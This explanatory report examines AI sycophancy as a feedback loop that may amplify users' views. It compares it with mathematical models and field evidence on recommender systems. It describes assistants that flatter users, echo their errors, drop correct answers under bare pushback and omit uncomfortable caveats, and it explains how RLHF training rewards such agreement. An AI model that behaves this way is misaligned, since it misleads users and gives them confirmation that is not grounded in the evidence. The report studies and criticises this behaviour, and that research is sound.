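# Sycophantic agreement as a feedback loop that amplifies users' views

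## Sycophancy, recommender systems and the outcomes to be told apart

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise users because of what they have said or seem to want, rather than on the merits. The assistants are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) observes that a chatbot will probably confirm a user's hunch that films are getting longer, and will probably also confirm the opposite hunch if asked whether they are getting shorter. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rolled back a version of its GPT-4o model because of such behaviour, an episode that *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions.

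Recommender systems, which pick the next video or song, are an older case of software giving people more of what they already favour. Researchers have worked out conditions under which this can drive a person's tastes to extremes.

### What a recommender system does

A recommender system chooses a few items for a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. Video platforms, music services, online shops and social networks all use such systems. The system predicts how much the person will like each item, using their past ratings and clicks and often the behaviour of people with similar histories. It shows the items with the best predictions, records how the person responds, such as by finishing a video, skipping it or buying a book, and uses those responses to update its predictions. Someone who finishes two chess videos is shown more of them, and if they finish those, the system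 recommends even more.

This cycle is a feedback loop, in which the output of a process returns as part of its input. A familiar example is the squeal of a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. If each pass through the amplifier returns the sound at 1.2 times its previous loudness, the sound is about six times as loud after ten passes and keeps growing until it reaches the limits of the equipment. A feedback loop can also let a sound die away. If each pass returns the sound at 0.8 times its previous loudness, a handclap fades to about a tenth of its original loudness after ten passes.

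United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* clearly describes the feedback loop between a user and a chatbot in four steps: the user offers a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, the user grows more confident and returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. The article also calls the resulting spiral "structurally guaranteed", but the four steps alone cannot support that claim. How far the user's view escalates depends on how much bolder each version is than the last, and on whether anything outside the conversation counteracts the escalation.

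### Forms of sycophancy

The most direct form of sycophancy is agreement with an opinion the user has stated. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave five assistants factual questions with a remark in which the user suggested an answer but said they were really not sure. Even this weak hint shifted the replies towards the user's suggestion. The assistants also commented more warmly on the same argument when the user claimed to like it. Because a wrong reply could also come from ignorance, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts an echoed error as sycophantic only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. For example, a model meets this test if it answers 6 when asked neutrally for 18 minus 12, but agrees with a user who believes the answer is 5.

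An assistant may also abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Sharma and colleagues replied to assistants' answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking whether the assistant was sure. They gave no argument or alternative answer, yet the assistants often apologised and switched to a false one. This behaviour resembles agreement with a stated opinion but seems to have a different mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined both behaviours in language models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and found that bare pushback engages a different set of heads from a stated opinion. A fix for one behaviour may therefore not affect the other.

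A third form is approval of the user's conduct, where there is usually no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, which they define as affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts what the user wrote but is still what they would like to hear, so a test that looks only for agreement with explicit claims would miss it.

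An assistant can also be sycophantic without openly endorsing the user's view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission and certainty matching among the modes of sycophancy. In omission, the assistant leaves out a caveat because raising it would be uncomfortable. In certainty matching, it replies with as much confidence as the user appears to have, regardless of the evidence.

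Researchers do not fully agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed most about whether it includes deferring to the person through tone or softened criticism. Test results also differ. Gemini is the most sycophantic model examined in a test of whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in a test of social validation, so a rate of sycophancy means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

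Sycophancy's effect on users' views is hard to judge when an opinion is contested, because there is no agreed answer to show when a model has agreed too much. One proposal, made by Atwell and colleagues and discussed by Ye and colleagues, is to test whether the model shifts towards the user's position more than a Bayesian reasoner, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, would given the same evidence. This provides a standard where there is no ground truth, though people can still disagree about what the rational shift would have been.

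Researchers running experiments on people face a related choice about what to compare an agreeing assistant with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add a third assistant that questions the user's views. The neutral assistant is the more useful comparison. If people who talk to an agreeing assistant end up with more extreme views than people who talk to a challenging one, the whole difference may have arisen because the challenging assistant made its users' views more moderate.

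### Why training can reward agreement

Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the assistant towards replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such pairs from a dataset collected by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the rater's choice, though raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

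In the idealised case analysed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief in 20% of its replies, and every endorsing reply scores one point above every correcting reply. With β at 1, the odds of endorsement grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and the share of endorsing replies rises from 20% to about 40%. A mild preference for agreement among raters can thus make an assistant strongly inclined to agree. If the original model almost never endorses the belief, the same training adds very few endorsing replies.

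Cheng and colleagues also point to a loop in which users prefer replies that agree with them and come back for more, and their preferences feed into the next round of training. This loop runs through the developer's data. It differs from the loop between one user and one assistant because it could make assistants more agreeable year after year without changing any single user's views.

### Extremity, certainty, entrenchment and narrowing

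Writers on sycophancy often say that it "reinforces" a person's views, but the word can refer to at least four different changes. Consider an invented user, Joan, whose town may close its high street to cars. She puts herself at 2 on a scale from −5 (firmly against) to 5 (firmly in favour), and her confidence in that position is 60 out of 100. When she reads a shopkeeper's letter about lost trade, she moves one point towards opposing the closure. Five of the last ten items she has read on the subject opposed it. In each later row of the table, only one of these numbers changes.

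| | Position | Confidence | Movement after the letter | Opposing items in the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan at the start | 2 | 60 | 1 point | 5 |
| More extreme | 4 | 60 | 1 point | 5 |
| More certain | 2 | 90 | 1 point | 5 |
| More entrenched | 2 | 60 | 0.2 points | 5 |
| Narrower reading | 2 | 60 | 1 point | 1 |

Attitude extremity is the distance of Joan's position from the neutral point. It grows if she goes from wanting the street closed at weekends to wanting it closed all year, though she may be no surer of the new view than she was of the old. Certainty is how sure she is of her position, and she might become convinced that closing the street only at weekends is right. Entrenchment is growing resistance to contrary evidence or argument. Suppose Joan has signed a petition and would be embarrassed to back down. Her position and her doubts are the same, but the letter now barely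 shifts her. Narrowing is a reduction in the range of views that reach her. If her news feed stops carrying the shopkeepers' side, the last column falls at once, though her opinion may not change.

People usually change in more than one respect at once, but psychologists have separated some of these changes in the laboratory. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on attitude certainty, describes an experiment by Tormala and Petty in which all participants argued against the same message. Some believed that its arguments were strong, others that they were weak. Nobody's position moved towards the message, so measuring positions alone would have shown no effect, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their own view.

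*Unpacking attitude certainty* divides certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. In its experiments, expressing an attitude repeatedly increased clarity, and learning that others agreed increased the sense of correctness. In a long chat with an agreeing assistant, the user keeps restating a view and keeps hearing agreement. The user might have gained some of the resulting confidence just by writing the view down several times, without any reply.

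Certainty often brings entrenchment. The same review reports that people generally resist attack better on attitudes they are sure of, although someone who becomes surer of having mixed feelings about a subject can be easier to persuade than before. The review also distinguishes resistance from persistence, which only means lasting over time. An opinion that nobody attacks may last for years and then collapse at the first good objection. If Joan is still at 2 a month later, this is no evidence of entrenchment unless she has met the shopkeepers' case in the meantime, and a narrow news feed makes that less likely. Detecting entrenchment requires giving people a counterargument and seeing how far they move.

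Summaries of the research do not always keep these outcomes apart. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that an agreeing chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and then describes the result as "further entrenchment of those views". The study he summarises, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* by Rathje and colleagues, suggests only that people's preference for such chatbots "may entrench beliefs". Neither measured increase shows how participants would have responded to an opposing argument afterwards.

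Research on recommender systems also blurs distinct outcomes when it uses "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" loosely. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) distinguishes the two. It uses "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content to serve, which is a form of narrowing. It uses "echo chamber" for a change in the user, in which repeated exposure to an item or category reinforces their positive or negative interest in it.

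### Preferences and beliefs

In that definition, an interest is a preference, meaning something a person likes or wants. A belief is something a person takes to be true. Joan's wish for a quiet high street is a preference, while her view that closing it would bring the shops more trade is a belief. Next year's takings could prove her wrong about trade, but not about liking quiet. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is "supposed to fit or conform to the world", whereas the world is supposed to match a desire.

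Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this does not work as a definition. Ordinary life also gives grounds for doubt, since people cling to beliefs long after the evidence has turned against them and give up desires they repeatedly fail to satisfy. Even if the definition fails, facts can correct a belief in a way that they cannot correct a taste, so a belief that no evidence can shift has come to resemble a taste in that respect.

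So a mathematical result about preferences need not hold for beliefs. A model of a recommender can reasonably assume that people come to like a kind of music more as they hear more of it, because there is no fact about the music for them to get wrong. Beliefs, however, should change with evidence. If an assistant would have confirmed either hunch about the length of films, its agreement is no evidence about films, and a user who realises this has no reason to become more confident. The user may also be able to check a belief directly, for example by counting the shoppers on the high street. Both points suggest that agreement will change beliefs less than exposure changes tastes.

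Sycophancy could also influence people more than a recommendation does. An assistant that tells Joan the research supports her view is making a factual claim, which a playlist doesn't do, and people reasonably believe a source they think is well informed. If Joan doesn't know that the assistant would have told her opponents that the research supports theirs, she may treat its agreement as independent support.

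Much of the evidence falls between the two categories. Psychologists define an attitude as an overall evaluation, and Joan's 2 combines her liking for quiet with her forecast for the shops. An experiment that finds increased support for a policy may not show whether people's preferences or their forecasts have changed.

In some models, recommender systems push users' preferences to extremes. The question is whether these models give good reason to expect that an assistant that repeatedly agrees with its users will entrench their beliefs.

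## How recommender models push preferences to extremes

A model of a recommender's feedback loop needs two rules. One describes how the system picks items and what it learns from the responses, and engineers know this rule because they wrote it. The other, the drift rule, describes how a person's liking changes after each item. Nobody knows the true drift rule, so a modeller has to assume one. Two models, from 2019 and 2021, predict that preferences become extreme, and this prediction comes mainly from the drift rule each model assumes.

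### A recommender that chases its user

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models matrix factorisation, a method that describes each item and each user by a short list of numbers. A film's numbers, *x*, might stand for how funny, long and violent it is, and the user's numbers, *u*, for how much that person values each quality. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the item's score, *s* = *u*·*x*. The system turns the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). A score of 0 means a 50% chance, 2 means 88%, and −2 means 12%.

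The system then picks an item at random, giving higher-scoring items better odds. An item with score *s* is chosen with probability proportional to *e*^(β*s*), a formula known as the softmax. The sensitivity β sets how strongly the system favours higher scores. With two items scoring 1 and −1, the system picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if β is 0.5 and 98% of the time if β is 2. As β grows without limit, the chance of picking the top item approaches 100%.

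After the user likes or ignores the item, the system adjusts *u* by gradient descent, a standard procedure that shifts the numbers so that the response would have been less of a surprise. The average adjustment is

new *u* = *u* + η Σ *f*(*x*) [π(*x*) − σ(*s*)] *x*

where *f*(*x*) is the chance of serving item *x*, π(*x*) is the true probability that the user likes it, and η is the step size. The bracket holds the error in the system's prediction. A system that predicted every response correctly would, on average, stop moving.

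The drift rule prevents this. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that the error is always

π(*x*) − σ(*s*) = γ α *r*(*s*), with *r*(*z*) = *K* *z* *e*^(−*z*²).

The drift function *r* has the same sign as the score, so people like what suits them a little more than the system predicts, and dislike the rest a little more too. The constant *K*, about 2.33, scales the function's peak to 1. The drift peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then fades, on the reasoning that someone with a firm opinion is unlikely to change it much. The factor α is the predicted probability of the less likely response, and it keeps π between 0 and 1. Thesensitivity γ, also between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user drifts, and the paper calls such a person a γ-sensitive user.

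Facebook, where three of the four researchers worked, describes this slight inclination to reinforce one's opinion as the "main assumption" of the research. The assumption is stronger than "slight" suggests, because the formula defines the user's true liking by reference to the system's estimate. The user therefore has no independent taste that the system could eventually estimate correctly. Each time the estimate reaches the user's true liking, the formula makes that liking more extreme.

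### One user and two videos

An example with a single feature shows this. Its figures are this report's calculations from the formulas above, not the paper's. Suppose that Joan, who mildly favours closing her high street to cars, uses a service with only two videos, one supporting the closure (*x* = +1) and one opposing it (*x* = −1). With one feature, her *u* is a single number. Let its initial value be 0.3, γ be 0.5 and the step size be 1.

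The system predicts a 57.4% chance that Joan will like the supporting video, while the drift rule gives a true chance of 71.0%. If the system serves that video, the error of 0.136 raises *u* to 0.436. If it serves the opposing video, the predicted chance that she will like it is 42.6% and the true chance is 29.0%. She turns it down more often than predicted, so *u* again rises by 0.136.

| Steps taken | *u* | Predicted liking of the supporting video | True liking | Size of the next step |
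|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 57.4% | 71.0% | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 60.7% | 77.2% | 0.165 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 74.3% | 84.6% | 0.103 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 80.6% | 84.8% | 0.043 |
| about 50 | 2.00 | 88.1% | 88.6% | 0.005 |
| about 7,800 | 3.00 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.00002 |

Joan's *u* would rise as fast if the service showed her only the case against the closure as it would if the service showed her only the case for it. The sensitivity β only affects which of the two videos she sees, so it doesn't change the rate either. Personalisation therefore has no effect on how fast *u* rises in this small case, although most people would blame it for the trouble.

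Changing the drift rule has a large effect on *u*, even with the same recommender. If γ is 0, every prediction is correct and *u* stays at 0.3. A γ of −0.5, which the paper does not allow, would describe someone who tires of whatever suits them. In that case, *u* falls to 0.16 after one step and to about 0.015 after four.

The table also shows the system's estimate rising by six percentage points between the fifth and tenth steps, while Joan's true liking barely moves. The vector *u* is the system's estimate of the user's preferences, although the paper often calls it the preferences themselves. Growth in *u* can partly reflect the system still catching up to what the user already likes.

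### What the lemmas prove

Kalimeris and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that if the items vary in every feature, the user and the system have only one fixed point, a state in which *u* stops changing. At that point *u* = 0, and the system predicts a 50% chance that the user will like any given item.

Lemma 2 says that from any other starting point the length of *u* increases at every step. The proof substitutes the drift rule into the update and rearranges the result as

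new *u* = (*I* + Σ *c* *x**x*ᵀ) *u*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and each *c* is a positive number that depends on the item and the moment. Every item therefore adds some stretching along its own direction, and no item shrinks anything. The numbers *c* are positive because the drift has the same sign as the score. If the items cover all directions, the whole vector must lengthen, so a user who starts near zero moves away from it.

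If the items' features are decorrelated, so that *XX*ᵀ is the identity matrix, where *X* is the table of all the items' features, the sum of a user's squared scores grows. Preferences therefore become stronger overall, but not necessarily for each item. According to Lemma 3, every non-zero score keeps its sign and grows in size, so every like and dislike becomes stronger. However, the published proof also treats *X*ᵀ*X* as an identity matrix, which is true only if there are exactly as many items as features, and the model assumes far more items than features. In a counterexample worked out for this report, with three items spaced evenly around a circle and two features, a faintly liked item can become faintly disliked in a single step. This happens because the system serves a well-liked item more often, and learning from that item lowers the score of another that points partly the other way.

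"Always grows" can also mean growing very slowly. Joan's *u* takes about 50 steps to reach 2 and nearly 7,800 more to reach 3. Growth can also have a limit, because the lemmas hold for any step sizes, including shrinking ones. If the system halves its step size each time, Joan's *u* keeps increasing forever but never passes 0.65, which corresponds to a predicted liking of 66%. Kalimeris and colleagues list the rate of divergence among their open questions. It is perhaps the most important of them for actual users, since a change that takes thousands of steps may never matter to a person who watches ten videos a week.

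### The simulations and the Facebook trial

The researchers simulated the process over a limited time, using 15 features. Some runs used 100,000 invented items and lasted 200 steps. Others lasted 750 steps and took their items and starting preferences from real ratings of films on MovieLens and songs on Yahoo, using the 50 people with the most ratings in each set. In every setting, *u* grew. The average predicted liking moved towards 100% for items with positive scores and towards 0% for the rest, and the system came to recommend mostly items similar to those it had favoured at the start.

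Here, with many items and features, the recommender's settings do matter. A higher β made the selection narrow faster in all the data sets, but it slowed the growth of *u* with the invented items and sped it up with the films and songs. More sensitive users, with a higher γ, became extreme faster. When the researchers replaced the average update with one based on random responses to 30 items at a time, *u* still grew, but the narrowing was weaker and varied widely between runs.

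The film and song data provide only plausible items and starting points for the simulations. The simulated viewers then respond according to the drift rule, and nobody checked whether the real MovieLens users had done so. The simulations show what would happen in a large catalogue if viewers followed the rule, but they cannot be evidence that viewers do follow it.

In one simulation, the researchers made 1% of the items "problematic", gave users an initial leaning towards them, and then reduced the share of these items in steps to 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the system became more likely over time to serve a problematic item. When users liked ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones, their response led the system towards the problematic ones. Slowing the updates of *u* weakened the effect.

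The paper also reports a large trial on Facebook's video recommender. The researchers used a classifier to find users for whom borderline nudity, which the platform permits, appeared in more than a quarter of the videos they saw in an average week. For three weeks, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

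This trial is good evidence about demoting borderline videos, but it did not test the theorem. The researchers did not measure whether exposure had increased anyone's liking for the videos, or whether that liking kept growing in the control group, and cutting the scores by 90% would be expected to reduce views anyway. Kalimeris and colleagues interpret the rise in engagement as a sign that the echo chamber had been giving users a bad experience. That may be right, but it does not fit their model well. In the model, people like high-scoring items even more than the system predicts, so replacing those items with lower-scoring ones should reduce likes. A simpler explanation is that the system had overestimated how much these users wanted such videos.

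### Weak and strong degeneracy

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 paper by researchers at DeepMind, models the user and the recommender separately. The user's interest in each item *a* is μ(*a*), which can be any number. High values mean the user is keen on the item, and very negative values mean they dislike it. Unlike *u* in the Facebook model, μ is the user's actual interest, which may differ from the system's estimate. The paper then examines what happens to μ if the system keeps serving the item for ever.

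It defines two kinds of degeneracy, using ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ for the overall distance between the user's interests at time *t* and at the start:

- Weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The interests eventually pass any distance one cares to name, though they may come back in between.
- Strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The interests pass any distance and eventually stay beyond it.

Both must happen with probability 1. Interest can grow without limit here, but the paper shows that the results also hold on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means getting arbitrarily close to an end. In its simulations, the probability of a click is σ(μ), so as the interest μ goes to infinity, the probability of a click approaches 100%.

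Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. Let *F*(μ, 0) be the probability that a user with interest μ does not become more interested at the next step. Besides a technical continuity condition, the theorem requires only a threshold μ° such that *F*(μ, 0) < 1 at or above it and *F*(μ, 0) > 0 at or below it. This means that a user at or above the threshold always has some chance of becoming more interested, and a user at or below it always has some chance of becoming less interested.

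Those conditions are so mild that we can infer little from weak degeneracy about how a person usually behaves. Suppose someone's interest moves one unit at a time, back towards neutral with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. This person is weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of moves away from neutral will eventually take them past any level. By the present author's calculation, they need about 630 steps on average to get 10 units from neutral for the first time and about 40,000 to get 20 units away. They spend nearly all of that time close to neutral, which few people would call an echo chamber.

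Theorem 2, on strong degeneracy, is closer to the ordinary idea of a runaway taste, but it needs a much stronger assumption. No single step may exceed some fixed size *c*, and the average step must be greater than some positive number ε once μ is high enough, and less than −ε once μ is low enough. Then μ goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. The assumption already includes very keen people becoming keener on average, by at least a fixed amount each time. The theorem adds that random setbacks do not prevent μ from eventually going to an extreme. A drift that shrinks toward zero as opinions become firmer, like the one Kalimeris and colleagues chose, would not meet the condition because it falls below any fixed ε.

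An appendix to the paper has a simpler version without randomness, in which each showing of an item changes the user's interest from μ to (1 + *k*)μ + *b*. Whether the interest becomes extreme depends on the sign of *k*, which is a property of the user. If *b* is 0, an interest of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 showings when *k* is 0.1 and shrinks to about 0.005 when *k* is −0.1. For any *k* between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −*b*/*k*, however often the system shows the item.

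### Five recommenders and a growing catalogue

The researchers simulated users whose interests could drift without limit and compared five methods of recommending items to them. At each of 5,000 steps, the system showed each user five of 100 items. A click on an item changed the user's interest in it by δ and a pass changed it by −δ, with a different δ between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item. The table ranks the methods by how quickly users' interests moved away from their starting values.

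| Speed | Method | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Knows each item's δ and serves the items with the highest |
| Second | Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly and serves the highest |
| Third | Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far and serves the highest draws |
| Fourth | Upper confidence bound | Serves untried items first, then those with the best click rates plus a bonus for rarely served ones |
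| Slowest | Random | Ignores the user |

Even serving items at random led to degeneracy. Each item appears about once in 20 steps, so it takes roughly 20 times as long to have the same effect as an item the system serves at every step. The paper concludes that "the recommender system can only slow down or accelerate the process of degeneration".

The paper overstates its result when it says that, by Theorem 2, a user's interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is true of items with a positive δ, but about half of all items have a negative δ. For those, a click makes the user less interested and a pass makes them more interested, so their interest keeps returning to neutral. These items satisfy Theorem 1 but not Theorem 2. A single simulation with one recommender therefore includes users whose interest becomes extreme for some items and keeps returning to neutral for others.

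Some attempts to slow degeneracy sped it up. Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's choices had this effect because it helped the Oracle find items with a higher δ than those it initially favoured. Only larger amounts of noise slowed degeneracy. A larger fixed catalogue sped up degeneracy under both oracles because it gave them a greater number of strongly reinforcing items to find, but slowed it under the other three methods, which spread their choices across more items.

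The researchers' preferred remedy is to keep adding items to the catalogue. In a finite catalogue, at least one item must be shown infinitely often, and if the user's preference for that item can drift without limit, it will. If new items arrive fast enough, the system can stop serving each one after a limited number of showings. In the simulations, random serving and the upper-confidence-bound method stopped degenerating when the catalogue grew with the square root of time, and Thompson sampling stopped when it grew in proportion to time. The two oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested. The Oracle kept serving the same favourites, while the Optimal Oracle kept choosing the items with the highest δ, whether old or new.

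The remedy assumes that liking one item has no effect on liking another. Kalimeris and colleagues seem right to criticise the model for this. A service can add chess videos every day, but someone who loves chess will treat the hundredth new video as more of the same. If the drift applies to subjects rather than individual videos, a growing catalogue protects the user only to the extent that it adds new subjects.

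### Other drift rules, other endings

Changing the drift rule while leaving the loop in place can remove the extremes. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) tried rules based on known psychological effects. One uses the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. This rule moves the user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards each item served. If the system keeps serving the same item, the user's preferences approach that item but never go past it. An item that already matches the user's preferences exactly doesn't change them.

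The model of Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, includes a pull back towards an inherent profile, the taste that a person brings to the platform. Each new profile is a weighted average of the inherent profile, the item just chosen and the current profile. Under a condition on the size of the item vectors, there is exactly one point at which the profile stops changing. Suppose that Joan's inherent position is 0.3 and she always watches a video at position 1. With the weights used in most of the paper's experiments, 0.15 for the inherent profile and 0.5 for a harmless item, her profile settles at about 0.84. This is a large shift, and might be a worrying one on some subjects, but it stops short of 1. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who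 also influence one another. Their opinions settle, and recommended content has less weight when their friends have more.

Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) point to a model of political opinion as a precedent for the shape of their drift function. In that model, from Sabin-Miller and Abrams's *When Pull Turns to Shove* (2020), a person's reaction to a message also rises, peaks and then falls, but it depends on the gap between the message and the person's own position rather than on how much the person already likes the item. A message a little more extreme than the person's view draws them towards it, one too far from their view repels them, and one that matches it exactly leaves them where they are. Sabin-Miller and Abrams note that nobody would change their beliefs in a perfectly targeted world. The 2021 function predicts the opposite, that a system matching its users perfectly would still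 shift their preferences. The two models would also give different predictions about whether an assistant changes a user's opinion by repeating it at exactly the strength the user gave it.

A recommender's choice of items can determine where a user's preferences end up, as well as how fast they change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) uses a self-reinforcing rule similar to the 2021 one. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. However, the model fixes the length of the preference vector at 1, so preferences can change direction but cannot grow. If the system keeps showing one item that the user likes even slightly, the user's preferences turn until they line up with it. With a step size of 0.1, someone who starts at an angle of 60 degrees to an item is within about 14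 degrees of it after 20 showings.

A recommender can also be designed to keep a user's preferences where they are. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable random mixture of items around the user's starting point can, with high probability, keep preferences close to where they began. The proof requires a varied enough catalogue, knowledge of the starting preferences and a user whose sensitivity declines over time. Repeatedly serving the closest available item doesn't work, because that item is rarely a perfect match and the user's preferences slowly drift towards it. Some variety therefore protects the user under this drift rule, whereas no choice of videos could have helped Joan in her two-video case.

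In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) modelled social influence in networks where people mostly know others like themselves. The population polarised only when people also showed biased assimilation, which means treating mixed evidence as favouring the side they already take. With a weaker bias, the model could end in consensus.

Psychology experiments do not support a single rule for how preferences drift. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people saw repeated pictures of invented but plausible products, and each extra showing raised their rating of a product's shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain fell to 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In other experiments, enjoyment fell with exposure. Listeners' enjoyment of a song dropped by 15 points out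 of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, and enjoyment of a painting dropped by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds each. These exposures are very short compared with years of using a platform, and Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their rules would fit platform data. They propose simulating a drift rule and comparing its predictions with how people behave on working recommenders. They think real users are unlikely to match a rule under which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time.

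## Whether the prediction held on real platforms

The amplification models predict that as someone keeps following recommendations, the recommended items become more one-sided and the person's preferences become stronger. Audits and browsing records show what platforms recommend and what people watch. Researchers have tested whether recommendations also change what people think by altering their feeds and then surveying them.

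### The amplification paradox

Many audits of YouTube use sock puppets, automated accounts that follow recommendations rather than personal tastes. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and argued that YouTube's algorithm directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Studies of real people have reached different conclusions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached radical videos through links on other sites. They did not watch more of these videos later in long sessions driven by recommendations. Chen and colleagues found that viewers of extremist videos tend to subscribe to the channels that carry them.

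Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask why an algorithm that favours extreme content does not drive people to consume it. They answer with an agent-based model, a simulation in which artificial users each follow simple rules. The model has 600 users, ordered from most left-wing to most right-wing, and 600 videos: 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Centre, 125 Right and 75 Far Right. Each video has a utility for each user, which measures how much that user values it. Centre videos appeal to a wide range of users, while Far Right videos appeal strongly to a few users at the right-wing end.

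The recommender uses collaborative filtering and has no information about utilities or politics. It finds the ten users whose viewing histories most resemble the user's and scores each video by how many of them have watched it, giving closer matches more weight. It then offers 20 videos the user has not seen, and the user picks one.

In one simulation, new users pick videos at random, as a sock puppet does. The system offers them more and more Far Left and Far Right videos, whatever video they start with. For users who start with a Far Right video, the Far Right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. That drift is modest, given that Far Right videos make up 12.5% of the catalogue. The drift toward extreme videos probably happens because their small audiences watch many of the same ones. A single click on one matches the user with people who have watched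 dozens more.

In the other simulation, users pick videos with a probability proportional to utility. Suppose three of the 20 videos offered are Far Right, and the user values each of them a tenth as much as each of the other 17. A bot would pick a Far Right video 15% of the time, but this user would do so less than 2% of the time. The choice then enters the user's history, and the system matches the user with neighbours who have similarly ordinary tastes. On average, these users watched less extreme content than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

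Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof" because it shows that one reasonable set of parameters can reproduce both findings. They did not try others. A more serious limit for the present question is that each user's utilities stay fixed. The simulation explains how bots can drift while people with stable tastes do not, but in the amplification models, tastes change. The protection also comes from extreme videos being niche, and would apply equally to other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry. Someone who does value Far Right videos will keep choosing them.

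Even studies that use bots do not reliably find drift towards extremes. Haroon and colleagues called the increase in extremity along their sequences of videos "substantively small". *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on a later study that used bots to separate the algorithm's influence from the user's. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of that study who also worked on the agent-based model, said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they do now. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes an audit in which Shorts recommendations moved from politics towards entertainment.

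Tests of chatbots can have the same weakness as these audits. A scripted user who accepts every reply may produce conversations that real users would not have, because real users can object or close the window.

### Cutting like-minded posts on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the feed experiments, which involved 23,377 adult Facebook users in the United States. For the treated group, the researchers demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the presidential election. Such sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (143 of 267 posts on a typical day) and 36.2% of what the treated group saw (92 of 255).

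If like-minded posts had been making people's views more extreme, the treated users should have ended up less extreme. The researchers had chosen eight measures in advance, including ideological extremity, hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The researchers also found no effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups.

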